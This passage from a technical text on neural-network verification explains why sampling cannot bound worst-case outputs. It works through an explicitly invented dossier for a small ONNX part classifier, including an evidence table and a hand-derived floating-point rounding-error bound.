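Even perfect sampling gives no guarantee about the worst input. If one input in a million produces an output that exceeds ε, 2,000 random samples have a 99.8% chance of missing every such input. A robustness proof is meant to cover these inputs, because an attacker may search for them. When the network takes many input values, random samples are also unlikely to reach the corners of the input region, where every value is at its limit and sums are often largest. But a single sample that exceeds ε is enough to refute the claim that every output stays within ε.

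Tests can also miss faults that appear only in some deployment environments. Szász and colleagues tried their altered networks in eight environments that differed in software, processor and batch size. One network behaved normally in all eight, although adding numbers in certain orders would still trigger its fault. Testing more images in those eight environments would not show how the network behaves in another that adds numbers in one of those orders.

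The assessor needs an equivalence proof or a calculated bound on the rounding error to set a limit that covers the whole region; an error budget for average accuracy is not enough.

### A worked dossier

The following example and all its results are invented. A sorting machine uses a small network to label parts as bolts, nuts or washers. The input is an 8×8-pixel greyscale image, with each brightness value divided by 255. The ONNX file has three nodes: a layer with 32 neurons, a ReLU, and a layer that produces three scores. Both layers use Gemm, the ONNX operator that multiplies by a table of weights and adds a bias. The network has 2,179 weights and biases in total.

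The team uses onnx2c to generate C code, which runs in 32-bit arithmetic on an embedded processor. The safety requirement is that the labels of 20 reference images stay correct if every pixel changes by up to five brightness levels out of 255, or about 0.0196 after scaling. The team verifies changes of up to 0.02, which leaves room for rounding in the division.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Gap that remains |
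|---|---|---|
| Signed hashes of the ONNX file, the properties, the preprocessing code and the C code | Everyone used the same files | How each tool reads them |
| Build records from the ONNX file to the firmware | The firmware came from this file with these settings | An unrecorded dependency or a faulty build server |
| Trained model and ONNX file differ by at most 10⁻⁶ on 1,000 test images | The accuracy measured in training applies to the file | Images outside the test set |
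| The verifier's exported graph has the same nodes, attributes and weights as the original | The verifier loaded the right network | Cancelling mistakes in the reader and writer, and errors in the bounding code |
| At 200 single inputs, the verifier's bounds agree with ONNX Runtime | The bounding code handles both operators correctly at those points | Errors that appear only for larger input sets |
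| "Holds" for all 20 properties with m = 0.05, from two verifiers with no shared code | v keeps the right label ahead by at least 0.05 | A mistake that both verifiers make |
| Two engineers review the C code | The program implements the formulas in the file | Human error, and faults in the compiler |
| 2,000 random images from the verified regions differ by at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ on the target | The program has no gross fault, and few such images exceed this difference | The worst image |
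| A rounding calculation gives ε ≤ 0.0002 | The outputs stay close for every image | The assumptions behind the calculation |

The rounding calculation is short enough to do by hand. One rounding in 32-bit arithmetic causes a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In the first layer, each neuron adds 64 products and a bias, so no term goes through more than 65 roundings. The team finds that the absolute weights and bias of any neuron add up to at most 8. Since no pixel value is greater than 1, the error is at most

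65 × 2⁻²⁴ × 8 ≈ 0.000031.

The ReLU can't increase this error. In the second layer, the absolute weights and bias for each score add up to at most 4, so the first error can grow to 4 × 0.000031 = 0.000124. This layer adds at most 33 roundings per term, on terms that total at most 4 × 8 = 32:

33 × 2⁻²⁴ × 32 ≈ 0.000063.

The two errors add up to at most about 0.00019. The team rounds this up to 0.0002, which also covers the tiny errors that can occur with numbers close to zero. By the transfer rule, the deployed program keeps the right label ahead by at least 0.05 − 2 × 0.0002 = 0.0496.

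The calculated limit is a hundred times the largest difference in the tests, but it covers every image in the regions and any order of addition. Using the test result alone would have given a lead of 0.049996, with no guarantee for untested images. The proven lead is large enough for the team to use the cruder calculated limit.

The calculation assumes that the program computes the formulas in the ONNX file and that the processor rounds according to IEEE 754, so it would not reveal a missing bias or a wrong weight. The code review and the 2,000 tests make such a fault unlikely but don't prove its absence. The team could reduce the remaining risk by running a verifier for C code on the program, which might be feasible for such a small network. The team should also test the whole machine with real parts, because a camera that delivers rotated images would invalidate the result without changing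 any file.

The dossier also shows which evidence the team has to renew after a change. If the team changes the compiler, it has to repeat the tests on the target and confirm that the new settings still meet the assumptions of the rounding calculation, but it can keep the proof about v. If it retrains the network, it needs new proofs, comparisons and hashes, and has to recalculate the sums of the weights. If it converts the network to 8-bit integers, it should verify the integer network itself.
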